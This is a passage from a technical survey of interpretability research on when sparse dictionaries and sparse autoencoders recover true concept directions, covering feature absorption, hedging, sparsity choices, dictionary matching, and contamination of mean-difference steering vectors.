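These directions are also perpendicular and of length 1. Each has a cosine of 1/2 or −1/2 with every original direction, so the two dictionaries are far apart. But the data contain only 24 different activations, from six pairs with four combinations of signs, and each is also a signed sum of exactly two of the new directions. For example, a₁ + a₂ equals d₁ + d₂, a₁ − a₂ equals d₃ + d₄, and a₃ + a₄ equals d₁ − d₂. Both dictionaries give all 24 activations the same probability, so we cannot tell which one is right, even with unlimited data. With many such blocks of four concepts, the number of equally good dictionaries grows exponentially with k.

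The example violates the third hypothesis of Garfinkle and Hillar, which here requires at least seven lists of strengths for each pair, no two of them on the same line through zero. The only lists available are (1, 1), (1, −1) and their negatives, which lie on two lines. The collection of supports does have the singleton intersection property, since concept 1 is the only one common to {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the same kind of check works for the other three concepts. The directions are also independent.

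Strengths that vary would expose the wrong dictionary. If concept 2 appears at half strength, then

a₁ + ½a₂ = ¾d₁ + ¾d₂ + ¼d₃ + ¼d₄

and the alternative needs four directions where the original needs two. A concept that is simply present or absent offers no such variation.

More co-occurrence can also solve the problem. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that, when all strengths are 1 or −1, the directions can be determined from the data if every set of three concepts sometimes appears together and the dictionary nearly preserves lengths. The number of inputs needed is at most polynomial in n and N, even when k is almost as large as n, though the search may take exponential time. They test a candidate direction by taking its inner products with the activations, which are all close to 0, 1 or −1 if the direction is a true one. In the example, d₁ passes because two contributions of ±½ add up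 to 0 or ±1. If three of the four concepts were active, the inner products would be ±½ or ±1.5, and d₁ would fail.

### Dictionaries of a different size

Nobody knows how many concepts a language model stores, so a learned dictionary almost certainly has the wrong number of directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) address this with three theorems in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which they have checked with a proof assistant. The theorems assume that x = Az exactly, that strengths are non-negative, and that no combination of 2k directions comes close to cancelling out.

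The first theorem applies to all dictionaries that, like A, reproduce every activation exactly. None of them can do this with fewer than k active concepts per input. Any dictionary with fewer than N directions must use at least 2k active concepts on some input, and any dictionary with exactly N directions and k active concepts is the same as A. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary that replaces "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. It needs fewer words for the usual scene, but describing a tree on its own takes a second word that means "no sidewalk".

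The proof for smaller dictionaries links each concept i to the directions that the other dictionary uses to rebuild aᵢ. If the other dictionary always uses fewer than 2k directions, every group of concepts is linked to at least as many directions as it has concepts. By Hall's marriage theorem, each concept can then be paired with a different direction, so the other dictionary must have at least N directions.

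This theorem requires every set of k concepts to occur on some input, with strengths that don't all fall in a few lower-dimensional subspaces. If a network activates France whenever it activates Paris, no text can meet that requirement.

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, has a weaker requirement and allows both errors and a dictionary that is too small. It concerns a dictionary of m directions, with m < N, whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The data must satisfy three conditions:

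- Exactly k concepts are active on every input.
- For every pair i and j, concept j is absent from at least a share ρ of the inputs that contain concept i.
- For each support, the strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no value too rare or too common.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain concept i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the m most common. If

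pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on m or N, the learned dictionary contains a direction close to aᵢ. One of its latents also fires on nearly the same inputs as concept i. Larger dictionaries therefore recover more concepts, starting with the most common.

The condition with ρ is a quantitative form of the singleton intersection property. Garfinkle and Hillar require at least one support that contains i but not j, while the recovery principle requires such supports to make up a minimum share. The proofs are also similar. Peng and colleagues show that for each accurately reconstructed support, some k learned directions span nearly the same subspace as the true ones. They then intersect the subspaces for all such supports that contain concept i. When ρ is small, the constant C in their proof grows in proportion to 1/ρ. For the same guarantee, a concept that appears without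 its companion 1% of the time must therefore be about ten times as common as one that appears without it 10% of the time.

The guarantee is weak in other ways. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers on the order of √m concepts, where √m is 256 for a dictionary of 65,536. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i, as is roughly true of words, T(m) remains large until m is close to N, and the theorem guarantees very little. For k = 32, the value of C in the proof is above 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem identifies which kinds of data permit recovery but not how large a dictionary must be. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of concepts in simulations.

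### Concepts that never appear without a parent

Many concepts are special cases of others. If the network activates France whenever it activates Paris, France is the parent and Paris the child, and ρ is zero for this pair. Peng and colleagues give an identity that describes what remains unknown. With p for the parent and c for the child,

zₚaₚ + z꜀a꜀ = (zₚ + λz꜀)aₚ + z꜀(a꜀ − λaₚ)

for any number λ. The right-hand side is another description of the same activation, in which the child's direction has shifted along the parent's and the parent is stronger whenever the child is present. If λ is zero or more, all strengths remain non-negative, and both concepts are active on exactly the same inputs as before.

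In the running example, France has the direction (1, 0) and Paris has (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. With λ = 0.6, the direction of Paris becomes (0, 0.8) and the cosine is 0. With λ = 1, the direction becomes (−0.4, 0.8) and the cosine is about −0.45. Which of these three descriptions is correct cannot be determined from the activations, so the measured overlap between a parent and its child depends partly on which of the equivalent dictionaries the learning method selects.

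France's direction and the strength of Paris are the same in all these descriptions. The probe (0, 1.25) reads Paris correctly for any λ, because it is perpendicular to France's direction. But the strength of France is uncertain, since we can't tell from the data whether France is more active when Paris is present. We also don't know what to add to x to strengthen Paris alone, because the candidate directions differ by a multiple of France's direction.

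The identity also shows that the singleton intersection property is necessary if sparsity and exact reconstruction are the only criteria. Whenever the property fails, some concept never appears without another, and shifting the first concept's direction gives a different dictionary with the same N and k. Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions together are sufficient.

A negative λ is possible only within limits, because it reduces the parent's strength, and the parent stays active only where zₚ is greater than |λ|z꜀. If both strengths are always 1 and λ is −1, the parent's strength falls to 0 whenever the child is present, and the child's direction becomes a꜀ + aₚ. The parent then seems absent from every input where the child is present, an error researchers call feature absorption.

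The third theorem of Peng and colleagues extends the recovery principle to families of one parent and two children. Whenever a family is active, its parent and exactly one of its children are active. The theorem requires that each child be chosen often enough and that, for any two families, each is sometimes active without the other. Under these conditions, for every sufficiently common family, the learned dictionary has one latent that fires with the parent and a separate one that fires with each child. The theorem does not guarantee the directions of the children, which the identity leaves undetermined.

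Other identification results for sparse autoencoders exclude hierarchies. Nelson and colleagues assume that, for every concept i, two randomly chosen inputs have some chance of sharing i and nothing else. They say this means, in part, that no two concepts always co-occur. The assumption is stronger than that, because any two inputs that contain Paris would also share France, even if France often appears without Paris.

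### Overlap, sparsity and sign

Even when the data determine the directions, other directions may score better on a given training objective. A common objective selects the dictionary that reproduces the activations with the smallest average sum of absolute strengths, which extends basis pursuit to unknown directions. For two concepts in a plane, a short calculation shows when the true directions are at least a local optimum, meaning that no small change to them improves the objective.

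Let c be the cosine between a₁ and a₂, and let s be the share of concept 1's appearances in which concept 2 is absent. Suppose that concept 1 is equally strong on average in both cases. Tilt the first direction slightly towards the second, so that d₁ is a₁ + ta₂ divided by its length, which is about 1 + tc for small t. Every activation then becomes

x = (1 + tc)z₁d₁ + (z₂ − tz₁)a₂

The first strength changes by tc times its size. On inputs that contain only concept 1, the second strength changes from 0 to −tz₁, which adds |t| times the size of z₁. On inputs that contain both, the second strength also changes by −tz₁, but if signs are random this makes no difference on average. Relative to the average strength of concept 1, the total changes by tc + s|t|. This is an increase for both positive and negative t exactly when

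|c| < s

The true directions can therefore be a local optimum only if, for each concept, the overlap is smaller than the share of its appearances without the other. For the running pair, the overlap c is 0.6 and the share s is 0.1, so the true directions are not a local optimum.

If strengths are always positive, the effects of inputs that contain both concepts no longer cancel on average. A tilt towards a₂ reduces the second strength on each of these inputs, and the condition becomes c > 1 − 2s. Overlap now helps, because merging two positive concepts into one direction reduces the sum less when they point in similar directions. If the learned strengths must also be non-negative, a tilt towards a₂ is impossible, because inputs with concept 1 alone would need a negative amount of a₂. A tilt away from a₂ always increases the sum.

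| Strengths | Required s if c = 0 | Required s if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | above 0 | above 60% |
| Positive, but learned strengths may be negative | above 50% | above 20% |
| Positive, and learned strengths must be too | above 0 | above 0 |

The first two rows describe failures of this objective, not limits on every method. Without noise, inputs that contain only one concept lie exactly on the two true lines, and a method that looks for such lines would find them. The result in the last row requires exact reconstruction. If the method allows some error to make the strengths smaller, a small tilt t reduces the total strength on inputs with both concepts by an amount proportional to t, but adds squared error proportional to t² on inputs with concept 1 alone. The optimum therefore always includes some tilt, which grows as the separating inputs become rarer.

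Requiring non-negative strengths also rules out the alternative dictionary in the example of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan. If all strengths in that example are 1, the alternative dictionary needs d₂ at strength 1 to represent a₁ + a₂ and at strength −1 to represent a₃ + a₄. But when strengths can't be negative, a property that can take either sign needs two opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues note that trained sparse autoencoders often contain such pairs. The absolute cosine within a pair is close to 1, so guarantees based on low coherence no longer apply, and the pairs use up to twice as many latents as necessary.

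### How much data is needed

Suppose Paris appears in one of every 10,000 inputs and France is absent from 1% of those. One input in a million then contains Paris without France. The probability that M independent inputs include no such case is about e^(−M/1,000,000), which falls to 5% when M is about 3 million. The number of inputs needed to reach 5% is inversely proportional to both the frequency of Paris and the fraction of Paris inputs that lack France.

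| Frequency of the concept | Share without its companion | Inputs for a 95% chance of one separating case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 30 billion |

Suppose each of 65,536 concepts has one companion like this, at the frequencies in the second row. About 14 million inputs then give a 95% chance that every concept has at least one separating case. The inputs have to be different texts, since repeated passes over the same data add no new cases. Peng and colleagues trained their autoencoders on about 90 million text embeddings, which would include about 90 inputs with Paris but not France if such cases occur once per million inputs.

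At least one case is needed, and more when the data are noisy. When two directions are nearly parallel, the data may be too noisy to determine them, even if someone who already knew the directions could tell the concepts apart. *Honest Physical-Support Inference after Latent Dictionary Learning* (2026) argues that one should then report only what the training data and the new input together justify. Error estimates that treat a learned dictionary's directions as known are therefore too optimistic for nearly parallel concepts.

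Rare cases also contribute little to an average. The proof of the recovery principle requires the learned dictionary's average squared error to be smaller than the frequency of the separating cases, which is one in a million here. If 32 concepts are active, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nearly perpendicular directions, x has a squared length of about 10. A dictionary that fails to reconstruct only 0.1% of that squared length has an error of 0.01, which is 10,000 times the limit. Its directions may still be right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

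A method that gives rare cases more weight can do better. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan study data in which a small share β of the inputs have random supports and an adversary chooses the supports of the rest. Their algorithm finds the most common concepts, reweights the data to bring out the others, and repeats. For low-coherence dictionaries and strengths with random signs, it finds every direction in polynomial time for k up to order √n, ignoring logarithmic and dictionary-dependent factors. With a smaller β, the algorithm needs more inputs, but its accuracy and the allowed k stay the same. So a small share of inputs that mix concepts freely, whether natural or made by intervention, can be enough to identify concepts that are strongly correlated in the rest of the data.

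## What do sparse autoencoders learn when concepts co-occur?

When concepts co-occur, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often learns blends of them, or a latent for a general concept that stays off when a more specific concept is present. In many of these cases, the activations contain enough information to separate the concepts, but a wrong dictionary gets a lower training loss than the true one. Larger SAEs with more active latents may avoid some of these errors. Such SAEs recovered both general and specific concepts in two text-embedding models.

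### What the objective rewards

An SAE with m latents computes

f = σ(Wx + u)

x̂ = Df + v

The rows of W are the probes, the columns of D are the learned directions, and u and v are constant offsets. The function σ sets low readings to zero, so only a few of the latent strengths in f are positive. The vector x̂ is the reconstruction of x. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

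|x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the latent strengths)

where a larger λ makes fewer latents fire. TopK SAEs need no such penalty. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest readings across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets individual inputs differ.

SAE training objectives don't measure whether a latent corresponds to one concept. An SAE can learn wrong directions for three reasons. The activations may not determine the right directions, as when two concepts always appear together. The true dictionary may have a higher loss than a wrong one, in which case more data and longer training won't help. Or training may get stuck before it reaches the best dictionary. Telling these apart requires knowing the true dictionary's loss, which nobody knows for a language model, so much of the evidence comes from artificial data.

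### Absorption

Suppose a parent concept is active on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%, always with the parent. Both concepts have strength 1, and their directions aₚ and a꜀ are perpendicular. One dictionary has a separate latent for each concept. In another, the child's latent has the direction aₚ + a꜀, and the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

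| | Separate latents | Combined child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | parent latent | parent latent |
| Parent and child (5% of inputs) | both latents | child latent |
| Active latents per input | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sum of strengths, directions of length 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The combined latent's value in the last row is higher than 0.25 because aₚ + a꜀ has length √2, so a latent whose direction has length 1 has to fire at strength √2. The combined version is sparser by either measure, so a sparsity penalty selects it.

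*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces this effect, called feature absorption, to the sparsity penalty. In the paper's proof, the child's latent includes a fraction δ of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent fires with strength 1 − δ when the child is present. Reconstruction is exact for every δ. If learned directions can have any length, the average sum of strengths is 0.30 − 0.05δ, so the loss falls steadily as δ increases.

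They also trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions, using the frequencies above. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAEs learned all four. When the child appeared only with the parent, the SAEs learned the absorbed version of that pair but still learned the other two concepts correctly.

With all strengths fixed at 1, it was impossible to tell from the activations which version was correct. Varying the strengths reduces this ambiguity. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, absorption became partial. The parent's latent fired at only 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1, and it didn't fire at all when the parent's strength was 0.75. The child's latent was supplying about 0.78 of the parent's direction, the part that was nearly always present.

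In another version, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The activations then determine both directions, because each concept sometimes appears alone. The SAE still absorbed about a third of the parent's direction into the child's latent. As a result, when the child appeared alone, its reconstruction had a squared error of about 0.10, compared with a squared length of 1. The objective causes this absorption because lower strengths on common inputs outweigh the error on rare ones.

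Absorption also occurs without a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 concepts. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15% of all inputs. Inputs therefore had 2.14 active concepts on average, but the SAE allowed only 2 active latents. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within that limit.

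For language models, the 2024 experiments used a spelling task, where the right answers are known. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection. They compared the latent that best detected each first letter with a linear probe trained on labelled examples, and no SAE performed as well as the probes.

One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had almost no effect after the researchers removed the probe's direction from it. The activations therefore contained the parent concept,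 "starts with S", and the model used it, even though the latent that appeared to represent it was inactive.

Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and it also appeared in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measured rates are probably too low, because they leave out cases where the parent's latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the parent feature together. But these models were small, and first letters are an unusually strict hierarchy because a word like "short" always starts with S.

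Feature splitting, in which several latents divide one concept into recognisable parts, is less harmful than absorption. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with lowercase l and uppercase L, and someone who finds both can combine them. Absorption leaves exceptions that are hard to guess from the examples on which a latent fires.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

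Absorption requires one latent for the parent and another for the child. A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies it using a single latent and two perpendicular concepts.

Suppose the latent fires at a fixed strength whenever concept 1 is present. To minimise the squared error, the offset v becomes the average activation without concept 1, and the latent's direction becomes the mean difference for concept 1:

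a₁ + (P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)) a₂

P(2 | 1) is the share of inputs with concept 1 that also contain concept 2, and P(2 | not 1) is the share of the remaining inputs that contain concept 2. The formula gives the earlier blend (1, 0.8) for the running example, and it predicts the sign of the blend in all four of the paper's cases.

| Concept 2 is | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Predicted amount of a₂ | Amount learned |
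|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent of concept 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 | none |
| a child of concept 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | about 0.25 |
| positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | positive with a low sparsity penalty |
| negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | negative |

For the child, the latent can also fire more strongly when both concepts are present. Without an offset, this raises the best amount of a₂ to 0.24, close to the measured value. The blend lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038, so a latent that mixes the concepts has a lower loss than one that represents concept 1 correctly.

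Raising the sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for the positively correlated pair, where the mixed latent also fires on some inputs that contain only concept 2. Mixing with a child concept or a negatively correlated concept doesn't make the latent fire more often.

When Chanin and colleagues added a second latent, the SAE learned both directions correctly for the positively and negatively correlated pairs. The data were therefore sufficient to learn them, and the failure came from combining squared error with a narrow dictionary. For the parent and child, adding a latent replaced hedging with absorption, so widening an SAE can fix one failure but cause the other.

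Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and measuring how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones. They compared this with the movement along random directions and with an SAE that received the same extra training but no new latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but still present at 65,536.

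In one example, a new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of the new direction fired on "rel", an attribute that such links use. Hedging would be expected in a related pair like this. The measure depends on absorption leaving the parent's learned direction unchanged, as it did in the small experiments. If that doesn't hold in language models, some of the movement could have a cause other than hedging.

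### Too few active latents

Dictionaries with enough latents also blend concepts if too few latents can be active at once. Suppose the running pair, whose concepts agree on 90% of inputs, has perpendicular directions, and a TopK SAE allows one active latent per input. The true dictionary leaves out one concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.45. A dictionary with the directions (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and a₁ makes an error only when concept 2 appears alone, so its average squared error is 0.025.

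With a BatchTopK SAE that averages one active latent per input, the true dictionary could reconstruct everything, because the SAE can use two latents when both concepts are present and none when both are absent. The limit has to leave room for the concepts that occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on five perpendicular concepts in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs. One concept was positively correlated with the other four. With an average of 2 active latents, which matches the average number of active concepts, the SAE learned the true directions. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each took on part of that concept's direction, even though training started from the true directions. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative part of it.

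Negative correlations are a particular concern for language because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

In a larger test with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average, they compared the learned dictionary directly with the true one. When both could use only 5 active latents, the learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the true one 4.88. They also prove that with fewer active latents than the correct number, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the squared error, so gradient descent moves away from it. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in this experiment would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

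Too many active latents also caused errors, but many latents remained correct, whereas with 5 active latents every latent was affected. An SAE that started with 20 active latents and gradually moved to 11 found the true directions, but one that started with 2 did not fully recover after moving to 11. This was a failure of training, because once 11 latents can be active, the true dictionary has a lower loss than the one the SAE learned.

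The concepts in these experiments had perpendicular directions, so co-occurrence alone was enough to make the SAE mix them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the sparsity at which the learned directions overlap least, measured by the average absolute cosine between them. In the artificial data, this gave the correct number of active latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the result matched the sparsity at which small groups of latents best detected labelled concepts, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. The rule could still give the wrong sparsity if the model itself stores related concepts in overlapping directions, as the networks of Prieto and colleagues did.

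### What the theory covers

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive the best SAE for a simplified case in which concepts occur independently and overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons. The SAE's encoder and decoder share weights, and it has no offsets or sparsity penalty. One best solution uses the true directions as both probes and learned directions, so its latent strengths are σ(AᵀAz), where A is the true dictionary.

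These strengths can be wrong even though the directions are right. For three directions 120 degrees apart and true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents fire at 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this error is unavoidable, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same x. But a search for the sparsest non-negative explanation would return those values and detect concept 2, which the SAE's single step misses.

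Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where concepts are so rare that an input with any active concept almost always has just one. This proof therefore does not cover co-occurring concepts.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) examines where training can get stuck when the encoder and decoder have separate weights. In its simplest example, one latent fires for two perpendicular concepts and its direction lies halfway between them, while a second latent never fires. As long as the same latent fires for both concepts, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss, even though a dictionary with one latent per concept would have zero loss.

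Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for many ways of assigning several concepts to one latent. They also show that if one latent can respond to all the special cases of a parent, another encoder exists in which one special case has its own latent and the parent's latent ignores it. This means an SAE can represent an absorbed pattern, but the explanation for why that pattern would have a lower loss comes from the calculation with 0.30 and 0.25 active latents.

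Their theorems replace the real loss with one that counts only inputs with a single active concept. If all concepts are equally common and k are active on average, this changes the loss by at most k² times the largest squared reconstruction error. The bound is therefore informative only when k is well below 1, whereas many SAEs use 32 or more active latents.

Their experiments give clearer evidence that the objective matters. On artificial data with 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions and about 10 active at a time, a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents found 85% of the concept directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A ReLU SAE found none. Its closest match to each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. Both SAEs used the same data, so missing information can't explain the difference, although better tuning might have helped the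 ReLU SAE.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a specific training algorithm recovers every concept direction if the data follow their statistical model. The algorithm adjusts each latent's offset during training so that the latent fires rarely but doesn't stop firing altogether. In the statistical model, activations are sums of concept directions with non-negative strengths, only a limited number of concepts are active on each input, and further conditions make the directions identifiable. There can be far more concepts than dimensions.

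The result shows that a one-step encoder can find the directions when the data meet certain conditions. It doesn't establish that co-occurrences in real text meet them. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a practical version of the algorithm matched the best reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and its latents were more consistent between training runs than TopK's.

### The case for larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues argue that many of these failures occur because the SAEs are too small or too sparse, and that common concepts reappear across dictionaries. If their recovery principle is right, larger dictionaries should keep the common concepts that appear in smaller ones. They tested this on two large embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which represent a whole text as a single vector.

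They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings from each model, increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as width grew. They matched two latents from different SAEs if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one partner. The table also includes matches between two Gemini SAEs of the same width that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

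| Width | Gemini, matched at every larger width | Nemotron, matched at every larger width | Gemini, matched with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the directions at width 4,096 therefore had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so chance can't explain these matches. Peng and colleagues also compared when latents fired, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7 across texts. By that measure, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents at width 4,096 persisted. In the larger dictionaries, latents that fired more often were much more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

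The next test compared SAEs trained on different texts, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that were not. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of SAEs. For principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation they explain, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. Similar data alone therefore don't make every method find the same directions. But different collections of text share many co-occurrences, such as Paris with France, so SAEs trained on different collections could still learn the same blend of two concepts.

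The most direct test used labels with a known hierarchy: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, Peng and colleagues chose the best single latent on one set of examples and tested it on another. Average performance was highest with a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies.

Some general concepts disappeared at middle widths and returned at larger ones. At width 512, one latent fired on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups that start with "a". At width 2,048, the best latent for "a" still fired on all words starting with "ah", but on only 24% of those starting with "ab" and 39% with "as". Other latents combined "ab" or "as" with part of the direction for "a". At width 131,072, the latent for "a" fired on 93% to 100% of the words in each group, and each group also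 had its own latent.

Peng and colleagues explain this with a parent concept, such as "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has one latent for these concepts, it learns a direction close to the parent's, with a little of each child mixed in. With two latents, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires for every pet. With three, it can represent the parent and both children separately. This last solution uses two active latents per animal instead of one, so it requires a higher limit on active latents as well as a larger dictionary.

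Repeating the test with 128 active latents at every width tested eliminated the loss of parents at middle widths. That loss was probably caused by too few active latents rather than by width itself. This supports the conclusion of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and helps reconcile the results with the 2024 finding that wider SAEs absorb more. A TopK SAE's training objective doesn't reward using fewer latents than the limit, so absorption loses its advantage once the latents for the parent, the child and everything else in the input can fire together. By contrast, a penalty on the sum of activation strengths always rewards absorption.

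In the largest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of latents in which the more general one usually fired when the more specific one did. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. General and specific latents therefore often coexist, but partial absorption is still possible because the criteria allow the general latent to miss up to about 30% of the specific latent's inputs.

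### What a match between dictionaries can show

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for isolation. An equal blend of two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for either. The mean-difference direction (1, 0.8) from the running pair would also match the true direction (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.78. Two SAEs with a high match rate have therefore found related directions, but some of those directions could still contain a large amount of a companion concept.

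Two SAEs can also agree because they share an error. If both allow too few active latents, training favors mixing correlated concepts in both, and their mixtures may match very well. The same caution applies when Peng and colleagues describe latents in smaller SAEs as mixtures of latents from the largest one. The comparison shows how the dictionaries relate, but it treats the largest dictionary as correct.

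Disagreement between SAEs is equally hard to interpret. At width 32,768, 45.5% of the Gemini directions had no match in an SAE trained with another seed. The two SAEs could have reached different local minima, or they could have had too few latents to represent every concept. If two SAEs each had 30,000 latents for 100,000 equally common concepts, they could learn only correct directions and still share 30% of them. The lower agreement at larger widths fits a shortage of latents, because the added latents mostly represent rarer concepts, which are less likely to match.

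Labelled examples give better evidence than matching does, especially when they separate a concept from those it usually occurs with. The test with words starting with "a" did this by checking the parent's latent on each group of words separately, which revealed the gaps at width 2,048. Such tests cover only concepts that someone has labelled. Peng and colleagues also tested only embeddings of whole texts. They leave language models' internal activations, where the earlier studies found absorption and hedging, for future work.

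## What else moves when one concept is steered?

At moderate strength, steering a concept mainly disturbs the concepts closest to it, because either the steering vector contains their directions or later layers read them along directions that overlap with it. At high strength, it also disturbs thousands of unrelated concepts. The linear model x = Az quantifies both effects, but it can't predict how a network will respond to a combination of concepts that never occurred in training.

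### What a mean difference contains

Most steering vectors are mean differences, which mix in the directions of co-occurring concepts. To see how much, suppose every concept is either absent or present at strength 1. Among inputs with concept i, the average activation is aᵢ plus every other direction aⱼ multiplied by P(j | i), the share of those inputs that also contain concept j. Among inputs without concept i, each aⱼ has the weight P(j | not i). Subtracting gives the steering vector

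vᵢ = aᵢ + sum of (P(j | i) − P(j | not i)) aⱼ over all j ≠ i

The weights depend only on co-occurrence, not on inner products, so they would be the same if all directions were perpendicular. More data doesn't shrink them, because they aren't sampling errors.

For the running pair, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the weight is 0.8, so the vector is a₁ + 0.8a₂ = (1.48, 0.64). Adding it raises the exact reading of concept 1 by 1 and that of concept 2 by 0.8. Its cosine with a₁ is 0.92. If the two directions were perpendicular, the cosine would be only 0.78, although the vector would contain just as much of a₂. A high cosine with a concept's true direction is therefore weak evidence that a vector contains only that concept.

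Contamination also differs between the two members of a pair. Suppose France is present in 5% of inputs and Paris in 1%, always together with France. The vector for Paris contains 0.96 of France's direction, while the vector for France contains only 0.2 of Paris's. Many weakly co-occurring concepts can together contaminate a vector as much as one strongly co-occurring concept. For example, a hundred concepts with perpendicular directions and weights of 0.1 add a vector of length 1, which is as long as aᵢ.

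Researchers usually write or generate their contrasting examples, so the shares in the formula are those of the contrast set, not of ordinary text. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built separate sets for warmth and sycophancy, but some examples still showed both traits. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0 and its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth raised warmth to 66.0 and left sycophancy at 84.5, but sycophancy may not have risen only because it was already near its maximum.

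*PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in partly the same direction, and attributes this to texts that describe anxious people as inattentive. The formula shows how such texts could produce this overlap even if the model stores the two traits along perpendicular directions, so the overlap between the true directions can't be inferred from the cosine between the estimated vectors.

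### A strong signal can come from the wrong concept

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a statistic that predicts whether a mean difference will steer well. They measured steerability as the change in the model's preference for the desired answer per unit of steering strength. The best predictor they found was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups of examples. Across 38 datasets and six models, it correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model.

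To find out why, they generated artificial activations from a known dictionary. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, −0.33 with the number of other active concepts, and about zero with the dictionary's coherence, which measures how much its directions overlap. The last result follows from the formula because the other concepts in these data occur equally often in both groups, so every contaminating weight is zero regardless of the overlap.

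When concepts co-occur, the ratio can rise while the vector becomes less accurate. If two concepts have perpendicular directions, are independent, and are each active on half of the inputs, the mean difference for concept 1 is exactly a₁ and the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. If they instead agree on 90% of inputs, the squared length of the mean difference rises to 1.64 and the variance falls to 0.18. The ratio rises to 9.1, but the cosine between the mean difference and a₁ drops from 1 to 0.78. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that a vector will change the model's behaviour, but not that it will change only one concept.

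### Steering along a direction or a probe

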